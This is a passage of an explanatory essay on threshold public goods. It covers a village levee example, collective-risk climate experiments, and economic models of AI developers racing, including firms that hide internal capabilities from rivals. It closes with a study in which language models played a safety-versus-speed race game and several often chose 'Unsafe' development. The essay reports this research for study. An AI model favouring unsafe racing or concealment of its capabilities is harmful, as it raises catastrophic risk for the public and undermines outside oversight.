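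So either some levels are worse than the ones below them, as Kagan and Barnett think, or an act can be wrong even if it is certain to make nobody worse off, as Prospectism implies. Either way, a torturer who has no idea what the others will do can't defend herself by saying that one switch makes no difference. But if she knows exactly how many other switches are on, Prospectism lets her flip hers in the case of burning and throbbing pain.

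### A threshold that no fact fixes

Hedden suggests a similar rule for vague thresholds, under which an act is wrong if its expected value is too low on every acceptable way of fixing the threshold. Suppose the village could count as reasonably safe after five, six or seven payments, and no fact settles which. A household that thinks each neighbour has an even chance of paying should contribute, because the expected value of its payment to the village is 12.3 if the threshold is five or six, and 8.2 if it is seven.

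But a vague threshold can excuse a household from paying when an unknown one would not. Suppose the household knows that exactly five others will pay. If the threshold is vague, its payment is worth 50 if the line is drawn at six and nothing if it is drawn at five or seven, so the rule lets it keep its money. If the threshold is sharp but unknown, with an equal chance of being five, six or seven, the same payment is worth 16.7 on average and the household ought to make it.

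It's doubtful, however, that a threshold like this is ever what matters. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post replying to Nefsky, uses her example of a village that overfishes. There may be no exact point at which the fish population stops being "healthy", but that is only a label. What matters is how well the fish can replace themselves, which gets a little worse with each fish or few fish caught. Likewise, in the flood example, the villagers presumably care about how often their houses flood, and each extra bit of bank makes flooding less likely whether or not the village counts as safe.

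Fairness is a harder case for this reply. Nefsky imagines a committee dividing a large supply of water between two communities with equal claims to it. An approximately equal division is fair, and giving one side a few more drops doesn't seem to make it less fair. The blog post suggests that each drop might make it very slightly less fair, but a commenter objects that rough equality may be all that matters. If the commenter is right, some of the things we care about may themselves be vague.

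### What changes for the five views

On the expected-value view, the shape of the threshold matters only because it affects the chance that the next contribution is the one needed. If the levee might need as little as one payment, a household should contribute even if it expects nobody else to. If the levee needs at least five, a lone payment is useless, so a village where every household expects the others not to pay can flood without anyone having done wrong.

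The view that nobody owes a contribution that changes nothing depends even more on the threshold's shape. It works well when the threshold is a known number of payments, but when a benefit rises by degrees, each contribution changes something. Barnett quotes Sinnott-Armstrong, for instance, as saying that even if his Sunday drive warms the planet by an infinitesimal amount, it causes no climate change and so no harm. If Barnett is right about drops of water, that inference is mistaken. Sinnott-Armstrong could still say that the harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure of the drive, but that is a claim about expected value, and he would need figures to support it.

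Hart's principle of fairness doesn't mention thresholds and applies to any good that people produce by sharing a burden. But what a fair person should do can depend on whether the threshold is known. When six payments were known to have completed the levee, the other four households did best to compensate the six, because more payments into the fund would have been wasted. If the levee might need as many as ten payments, each further payment adds 5 to the village's expected benefit, so the four should pay into the fund. Glover's remark that nobody has to vote harder because he stays at home doesn't justify refusing, since each refusal lowers every neighbour's expected benefit by 0.5.

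Among the views about taking part, Wieland and van Oeveren's gives people the same reason to contribute whatever the threshold's shape. Nefsky designed her account for cases in which no single choice seems to make a difference, so it doesn't need a sharp threshold. It needs only that the result could still go either way. When the threshold is unknown, the result can remain open after six or even nine households have paid, and a household that pays late can still help. But if Kagan and Barnett are right, there are fewer cases in which only her account can explain why people should contribute.

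The assurance view is much weaker when benefits rise by degrees or the threshold might be very low, because a household that pays alone is no longer certain to waste its money. Assurance doesn't move a selfish household in the one-to-ten case either, since paying costs it more than it gets back however many others pay. A refund can help if the builder collects the money before finding out how much the levee needs. The fourth household to pay then expects 1.6 if it pays and 1.5 if it doesn't, and the fifth expects 2 either way, so four or five selfish households will pay instead of none. A contract that binds everyone only if all ten sign works better still, because each household gains 4 by signing and gets nothing if it refuses. An impartial household need not wait for the contract, since its payment is worth 5 to the village even if nobody else signs.

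## How often groups reach a threshold in experiments

On the expected-value, fairness and assurance views, a household's duty to contribute to the levee can depend on what its neighbours will do. The examples so far have represented the neighbours' behaviour with an assumed number, p. Experimenters have measured how people behave in similar situations, usually by giving each member of a group some money that they risk losing if the group misses a target.

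Someone can use the results to judge when to rely on others, but not to work out what she owes. If most players in a game keep their money, a lone contribution would probably be wasted, but those who kept it may still have done wrong.

### Six players and a target of 120 euros

Much of this research uses a game introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they may lose all of it. A player who gives €2 every round contributes €20, an equal share of the target.

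Milinski and colleagues varied the risk of losing the money, with ten groups at each level.

| Chance of losing the rest if the group misses the target | Average left to each player if nobody gives | Left to each player if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

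Players in the bottom row did better on average by giving nothing, so their result is not a failure of cooperation. In the middle row, the two policies leave the same amount on average, so the only reasons to give are a dislike of risk or an interest in the fund's purpose, which was to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Only the groups in the top row had a lot to gain by reaching the target, and half of them missed it.

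Even so, giving was a good bet in the top row. Suppose a player thinks that the other five will either give exactly €100 between them, so that her €20 completes the fund, or give so little that the group fails whatever she does. If she gives €20, she ends up with €20 in the first case and an average of €2 in the second. If she gives nothing, she ends up with an average of €4 in either case. So giving leaves her better off on average if the chance of the first case is more than 1 in 9. A player who expected her group to do as well as Milinski's could not easily excuse herself by saying her money would probably be wasted.

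Later groups with the same target did better. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues repeated the 90 per cent version with members of the public at a fair in Barcelona, and every group succeeded. Two other teams replaced the 90 per cent risk of losing everything with a certain loss of 90 per cent, which is the same average loss, and let players propose a total for the group. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues ran their version in Germany for *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2011), and all ten groups succeeded. Hurlstone, White and Newell ran theirs in Australia for *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), and nine out of ten groups succeeded.

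The proposals may have helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the players in Barcelona made none. The fund there paid for planting trees, and the players were not mostly students, but it isn't clear that either fact mattered. Strangers seem more likely than not to reach a target when they know what it is and have a lot to gain from reaching it, though success rates vary across these experiments.

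The stakes were also small. Players in Barcelona won about €18 on average, and their ten decisions took 82 seconds in total. People may well behave differently when they have to give up part of their income for years, though it is hard to guess whether they would be more careful or more selfish.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups of ten played a single round of contributions. Each player had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

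If everyone buys 15 chips, each player gets €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody buys any. When the other nine have bought 15 each, a player who buys none saves €6 but forgoes €15.75. Everyone buying 15 is therefore stable, as was exactly six households paying for the levee.

In three other versions, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss, the threshold, or both after the players had bought their chips. Ten groups played each version.

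| Loss to each player | Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference to contributions, but uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved them. Only four of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The highest chance among them was 20 per cent, and all four suffered the loss after the wheel was spun.

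The incentives explain much of this. Within the range from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each player also gets the ordinary €0.05, so a €1 chip brings its buyer €0.20 and the whole group €2. Buying a chip therefore benefits the group at the buyer's expense, as it did when the levee might need anything from one to ten payments.

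Suppose an impartial player expects her group to behave like the average one in the third row. The other nine will buy about 69 chips between them, so the group will fall short of 100 even if she buys all 20 of hers. Her ten cheap chips would cost €1 and her ten expensive ones €10, and each set of ten would bring the group €5. On the expected-value view, her low expectations therefore excuse her from buying the expensive chips but not the cheap ones. In this version, 36 per cent of the players bought exactly ten chips and 30 per cent bought none.

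If all ten players expect this, each loses €15 that they could have saved, like the ten households that each expect nobody else to pay. The players' pessimism was accurate in the experiment, but they might still have been able to do something about it.

### When to trust a pledge

Players kept their pledges much more often when they knew the threshold. In those two versions, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged. These players also proposed higher totals, averaging 166 chips, and Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from a questionnaire that they did this partly to encourage others to buy more.

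This matters for the assurance view because a non-binding pledge can give people good reason to contribute when whoever made it would lose by breaking it, but gives them much less reason when that person would gain. The fact that most people broke their pledges doesn't make breaking them permissible. A player who pledged 20 chips to encourage the others and then bought none gave anyone who relied on her a reason to complain.

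A group that leaves no margin for error can fail even if its members are very reliable. In the version with a certain loss and a known threshold, both failures happened because one player bought far fewer chips than pledged. The lowest total in this version was 136, and two more chips from each of the other nine players would have prevented the loss. One default is also enough to cause failure when a lottery picks exactly six households to pay for the levee. If each of ten players is 98 per cent likely to keep a pledge, all ten will do so only about 82 per cent of the time.

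### How much uncertainty is too much

The range from 100 to 200 chips is very wide, so Barrett and Dannenberg went on to test narrower ones. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, first worked out where selfish players should stop cooperating. A €1 chip really costs its buyer €0.95, because she gets €0.05 back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, her chip has about a 1-in-w chance of saving her €15. It is worth buying if

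15/w > 0.95,

which means that w must be less than about 15.8. Selfish players should therefore be able to cooperate when the threshold is between 145 and 155 chips, but not when it is between 140 and 160.

| Chips needed | Groups that bought enough to be safe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
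| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, no group avoided the loss. These results are close to what the theory predicts, but the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence comes from thirty groups of students at one German university.

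The dividing line also depends on the payoffs. If each player had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula would have put the line at about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. So we can't conclude that people in general cooperate only when they know a threshold to within a few per cent.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg report that groups bought an average of 49 chips with no threshold, 77 when it was between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. People gave more because of the danger when the threshold was uncertain, but the extra chips brought only the ordinary €0.05 each and didn't prevent the loss.

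### Rich players and poor players

In these games, everyone started with the same amount of money and no prior contributions. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues changed this in the game with €40 each, a target of €120 and a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. A computer made the contributions for the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the others, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players and nothing from three "rich" ones. Either way, the fund held €36 when the players took over. In some groups, players could also announce how much they meant to give, without having to keep to it.

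| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Both inequality and pledges seem to have mattered, but each condition had only ten groups, so the results are uncertain. Even the largest difference, between two successes and six, is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

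The poor players had good reason to wait for the rich. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would end up with €26 and a poor one with €14. A poor player could also expect €14 on average if nobody gave anything more, because she would have an even chance of keeping her €28. She therefore gained nothing on average from an equal division of the remaining cost, and under the fairness conditions for the tiger fence she would not owe an equal share.

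In successful groups, the rich made up for the earlier inequality, so that everyone gave about €20 over the whole game. In failing groups, the rich gave less than €13 each, while the poor gave about €18. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor players but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more once the players took over. A group can miss a target that all its members want to reach because they disagree about how much each should give.

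But groups can reach a target without sharing the cost fairly. In Barcelona, Vicens and colleagues gave some groups unequal starting amounts, from €20 to €60 per player. All of these groups reached the €120 target. The poorest players gave about 71 per cent of their money and the richest about 47 per cent. The richest still gave twice as many euros, so whether they gave too little depends on the standard. They did if everyone should give the same proportion, or if everyone should finish with the same amount, in which case the poorest owed nothing.

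Communication other than pledges also helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but players who were already willing to give were less likely to stop when the fund fell behind.

### When nobody knows the odds

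Players who don't know the threshold may also not know how likely each possible threshold is. Dannenberg and colleagues tested this with a threshold that could be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. Some groups knew the odds. In one of the other versions, a participant in a separate room set the odds by distributing 50 balls over a blank grid, without knowing what they were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew these odds during the game.

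All ten groups gave at least €120 when the threshold was certain to be €120. Two out of ten did when every possible threshold was equally likely, and none did when the participant's grid set the probabilities.

Yet €120 is a misleading test of success here. Giving more raises players' chance of keeping their remaining money but leaves them less to keep. When every threshold was equally likely, the best total for the group was €100, and the groups gave an average of about €101. They gave less than groups with a known threshold because giving less made sense, not because they had stopped cooperating.

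When the odds were unknown, contributions were lower and much more erratic. With the participant's grid, one group gave €6 in the first round and ended with €26, while another gave €14 and ended with €118. Across the experiment, 31 per cent of players said they had cut their contributions after seeing others give little, while only 6 per cent said they had given more after seeing others give a lot.

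A generous start may encourage people to keep giving, but generous people would give more in both the first round and later ones even if they had no influence on each other. Someone deciding whether to go first therefore can't learn from these results how much difference her example would make.

### Warnings that arrive halfway through

People sometimes learn more about a threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether this helps groups reach it, using groups of six people with $40 each. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of them learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. They didn't know in advance that they would learn this.

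| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 halfway through | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 halfway through | 7 of 10 |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. The number of successful groups also rose from three to seven, but with so few groups this increase could be due to chance.

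Eight of the ten groups that got the precise warning also gave too little to be certain of reaching the threshold. If each player gave $20 in total, the group had an even chance of reaching it, and each player could expect to keep $11. If each gave $22, the group was certain to reach it and each kept $18. Self-interest partly explains the shortfall. If the other five give $22 each, a player who gives $20 instead gains $0.50 on average, while the others lose a total of $6.75. On the impartial test, she clearly ought to give the last $2.

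*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 150 online groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £0.50 each, and again lost 90 per cent of what was left if the group missed the threshold. All 25 groups that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, compared with only 64 per cent of those that knew it was 150.

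So knowing the threshold isn't enough if reaching it takes most of what people have. At a threshold of 100 tokens, a player who gives an equal share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. At 150, she gives 30 and keeps only 10. If nobody gives anything, she keeps 4 in both cases. By the same reasoning as in Milinski's game, she needs much more confidence in the others at the higher threshold, because giving an equal share leaves her better off on average only if the chance that it completes the fund is more than 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 9 at the lower threshold.

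Uncertainty about the threshold did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game. When the threshold could be between 50 and 150 tokens, 80 per cent of groups gave at least 100, and contributions were not significantly lower than when the threshold was known to be 100. But when it could be between 100 and 200, only 28 per cent of groups gave at least 150.

Other groups started with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought. Some heard that it was between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155. Both warnings raised contributions sharply, but only 28 per cent of groups given the first warning and 36 per cent of those given the second reached 150 tokens. Neither did significantly better than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start.

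The warned groups had little room to respond. A group that had given 50 tokens by halfway, on pace for a threshold of 100, needed another 100 to reach 150. Players could give at most 4 tokens a round, so all five had to give the maximum in every remaining round. A player willing to do that would still have failed if any of the other four had given less even once.

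## Whether safety among competing AI developers is a threshold good

In the experiments, the researchers decided what the good was, what it cost and what would happen if a group fell short. Nobody can set these terms for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). People use "AI safety" for several goods, and only some of them have a threshold. Whether one developer's contribution could be pivotal therefore depends on which good we mean.

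### Several goods under one name

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask whether AI safety is a global public good like a stable climate or the eradication of disease, which benefits every country, even those that did not contribute. They see a free-rider problem. A company that makes its systems safer pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others, so each company has a reason to spend too little and rely on the rest.

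Safety can mean knowledge about how to make AI systems safe. If this knowledge grows through many small findings, its value is simply the sum of the contributions. If one company might discover a method that makes the other companies' methods unnecessary, it is closer to a best-shot good. Either way, research doesn't have to reach a fixed total before it is useful. The knowledge may not even be a public good, because a company can exclude others by keeping its findings secret or selling them.

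Nobody can exclude a rival or a foreign country from the benefits of avoiding a worldwide catastrophe. If any developer could cause one, avoiding it resembles a weakest-link good, because one developer's care can't make up for another's recklessness. The resemblance is only rough when we think in probabilities. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of the others. The world then has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through the year. If one developer lets its risk rise to 10 per cent, the world's chance falls to 83 per cent. Now suppose that another developer's risk is 50 per cent. The developer with the 10 per cent risk can still raise the world's chance from 42 to 46 per cent by cutting its risk back to 2 per cent. A reckless rival therefore makes a developer's care less useful but not useless, whereas a household's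 payment for the levee is useless if too few others pay.

The clearest candidate for a threshold good is keeping AI capabilities within what safety methods can handle. Suppose existing methods can reliably control AI systems only up to some level of capability. Developers can then keep everyone safe by staying below that level until the methods improve. They contribute by holding back, as the factories do by limiting their smoke.

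Blomquist and colleagues also point out where the label "public good" fits badly. It may suggest that everyone shares the responsibility, when a few companies and governments make the decisions that matter. Most countries couldn't build the most advanced systems, so they can't contribute by holding back. Safety work can also be hard to separate from work on capabilities, since some safety measures need very capable AI systems to work at all, and others make systems more capable and so can add to the danger. Safety requirements could also get in the way of using AI to reduce poverty, which would put some of the burden on countries that did nothing to create the danger.

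The economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have the means and the motive to provide a good whatever everyone else does, adds another complication. Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might set and enforce safety standards mainly for its own benefit, and protect other countries in the process. This would be enough for a best-shot good, but not if a rival power could still cause the catastrophe. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that governments acting separately may provoke each other to race.

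### Two firms and a moving threshold

After several heads of AI companies called in September 2026 for slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-seeking firms would slow down without being forced to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its development so far. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

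The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both firms face a hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time, which can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm races by developing at speed 1 and paces by developing at speed g, which keeps it level with the threshold.

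Neither firm can make the threshold rise faster, so they can contribute only restraint. If they start level, both have to contribute, because one racing firm takes the frontier as far above the threshold as two would. So in this model safety is a threshold good that requires restraint from every firm at the frontier, which also makes it a weakest-link good. But a firm that is behind can race to catch up without adding any risk, and in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy it does so while the leader waits.

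A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate, β, with its rival's. If both firms advance together, each firm's profits therefore grow by α − β for every unit of capability. Suppose both start exactly at the threshold and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no risk of disaster, so for every 1 of current profit the future is worth

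1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race, their profits grow faster but may stop at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh sum up this danger as an effective hazard, h, which is the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, perhaps changing, one. Racing is then worth

1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

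The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, it equals 0.05. With time measured in years, the firms then do better by pacing if racing would carry a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 per cent.

### When self-interested firms hold back

This condition compares two things the firms might do together, but doesn't show what either firm would do on its own. To work that out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, focusing on strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. They find that two cut-offs matter.

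The lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β), the same as in the comparison, because a firm that starts level and races can never fall behind, so it gets at least the payoff of joint racing whatever its rival does. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, neither firm will accept joint pacing. The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If this firm slows down, it loses growth of its own worth (1 − g)α, and its rival doesn't offset any of that loss by slowing down too. The danger therefore has to be greater before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

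To find the upper cut-off, we need α itself, not just α − β. Suppose α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, and the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader passes the threshold. The cut-offs are then 0.05 and 0.15, and joint pacing is worth 10.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
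| 0.10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.18 | 4.3 | Pacing only |

In the top row, the firms race although this gives them about a 26 per cent chance of causing a disaster within ten years. Both prefer racing, so as far as their own profits go, this isn't a failure to cooperate. But the firms count only their lost profits, and a disaster would presumably hurt many other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took this harm into account.

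The middle rows most resemble the levee. Both firms would be better off pacing, but if each expects the other to race, each does best to race too. Regan's Whiff and Poof are in the same position when neither expects the other to push his button. A leader that slowed down alone would get a short period without risk, and then its rival would catch up and keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with different numbers, a leader would lose only about 1.5 per cent of its payoff this way. So a firm that cared even slightly about other people's safety might slow down for a while, but that alone wouldn't produce lasting safety.

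In the bottom row, both firms always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the danger is so great that a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't. This doesn't happen with the levee, because a household that pays alone gets nothing.

If both firms are already above the threshold, pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because their existing capabilities remain dangerous until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.10 and the other numbers above, a pause is better for the firms than racing only if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years. If it will take longer, even firms following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy would race.

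Cooperation between the firms also needn't make anyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can respond to the whole history of each other's behaviour, the firms can sometimes earn more than by pacing if they take turns, with one developing beyond the threshold while the other holds back. The numbers in the middle rows meet the conditions for this arrangement, which would expose everyone to a risk that pacing avoids.

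### Development that rivals can't see

So far, the analysis has covered only firms that can see what each other is doing. Companies often use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time. They assume that a system brings in no profit and creates no danger until its release.

If one firm secretly races while the other paces, its lead grows by (1 − g) for each unit of time it goes unnoticed. In the example above, once the new systems are on sale, the cheating firm's profits grow by 0.2 a year, compared with 0.05 if it had kept pacing. Its rival can start racing when it finds out, but can't take away the lead.

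How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the danger. With a hazard of 0.06, the firms can sustain it only if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about a year, while with a hazard of 0.10 the limit is about 5.8 years. Below the lower cut-off they can't sustain it at all, and above the upper one they can do so however long the delay. (With any delay, however, joint racing is also an equilibrium under the less demanding test that Fudenberg and Koh use here.)

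Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms might benefit from letting an outside evaluator track and report their internal progress. In the middle region, this would inform the rival and also reduce what each firm could gain by cheating. It would be even more valuable if systems could cause harm before their release, a possibility the model leaves out.

### When firms choose how safe to be

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an earlier model in which the advantage of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers in that model decide once and for all. No developer can slow down because a rival has done so, or speed up to punish a rival that cheats. Such responses sustain pacing in the newer model.

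In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also assume that firms decide once and for all, but they ask how the number of firms changes the result. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A firm can therefore contribute to safety by spending on it, not just by waiting for it to improve. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

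The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of four firms has an equal chance of being first. If AGI goes well, it is worth 100 to the winner, but there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 60. A firm that races can expect

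¼ × 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = −9.

If one of the four firms pulled out and the other three carried on with the same risk of catastrophe, it could expect −24. It would gain by pulling out only if its withdrawal cut that risk to below 15 per cent. If nobody built AGI, all four would get 0. With only two firms, each could expect +6 from racing, so the critical size in this example lies between two and three.

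Each firm in the example does better by racing whatever the others do, so the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, not a threshold problem. If a firm reliably learned that the other three had stopped, it would find racing more attractive, since it could expect 36 by racing alone. Assurance that the others will stop therefore wouldn't be enough, and the firms would need an agreement that bound them all.

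In the full model, one firm has more scope to influence the others. According to the University of Chicago article, if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, which may leave them all better off. With the levee, by contrast, a household that is certain to pay may make it easier for a selfish neighbour to keep its money. The researchers also find that limiting firms' computing power can backfire. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources may make AI safer, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* adds that consolidation, or a cautious publicly funded project, could help in some circumstances.

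These results depend on everyone facing the same danger. A firm that could escape the catastrophe by pulling out would have a good reason to stop racing once the expected value of racing was negative.

### A provider and its customers

Competition can have the opposite effect on everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that pay to use it. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model to answer questions about cancelled bookings. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then agrees a fee with each firm. Each firm can afterwards pay for extra safety training of its own.

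The firms free ride on the provider. If the provider's spending is n and a firm's own is k, the firm's level of safety is

k + n^ρ,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data. Each firm has a level of safety that suits it best, and adds only what the provider has left undone. Suppose that level is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider spends 36, this counts as 6 and each firm adds 4. If the provider spends 64, this counts as 8 and each firm adds only 2. The extra 28 saves the firms money without making anyone safer. Only when the provider spends more than 100 does the total rise above 10.

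Tsoy finds that the provider may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because its work helps every customer but its fees recover only part of the benefit. These firms would together be willing to pay more for a safer model, but negotiating separately doesn't produce that result. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The firms themselves tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because accidents are costly and a firm with lower costs can take business from its rivals.

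This is a kind of free riding without a threshold. Accidents become steadily less likely as spending rises, so no payment is pivotal as the sixth payment for the levee is. The provider's work also isn't strictly a public good, because the provider can refuse access to anyone who doesn't pay. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that more competition makes an AGI race more dangerous. A company might have good commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing mistakes but weak ones to prevent a disaster that would ruin its competitors too.

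### Racing in the laboratory

All these models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants online, and in each round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in every round:

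| | Other player chooses Safe | Other player chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Payoff from Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or each player got 50 if they were tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

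Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each on average. Two who always choose Unsafe get about 61 if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. So at the lowest risk they lose nothing on average by choosing Unsafe, but at the higher risks they would do much better if both chose Safe. Even then, a player gains by being slightly less careful than a cautious opponent. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe once against someone who always chooses Safe has a 10 per cent chance of a setback, but gets about 99 on average instead of 59.

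Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference among the 243 people who completed those two versions. They also separately measured people's general willingness to take risks, which didn't predict their choices either. After seeing the first results, they added the 10 per cent version, and people chose Unsafe more often there than in the other two.

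Their main conclusions come from looking for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest is that people followed their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The claim about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, has less support. In that same analysis, players who were further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more complicated analysis, being ahead made people more careful after a round in which both had chosen Safe, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the researchers left out the players' first choices.

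In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with seven language models as players. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Most of the models behaved much more uniformly than people did.

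Pham and colleagues then tested races with three to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. For GPT-5-nano, the effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. When the instructions didn't describe the company's boss, it chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When they described a boss who liked taking risks, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

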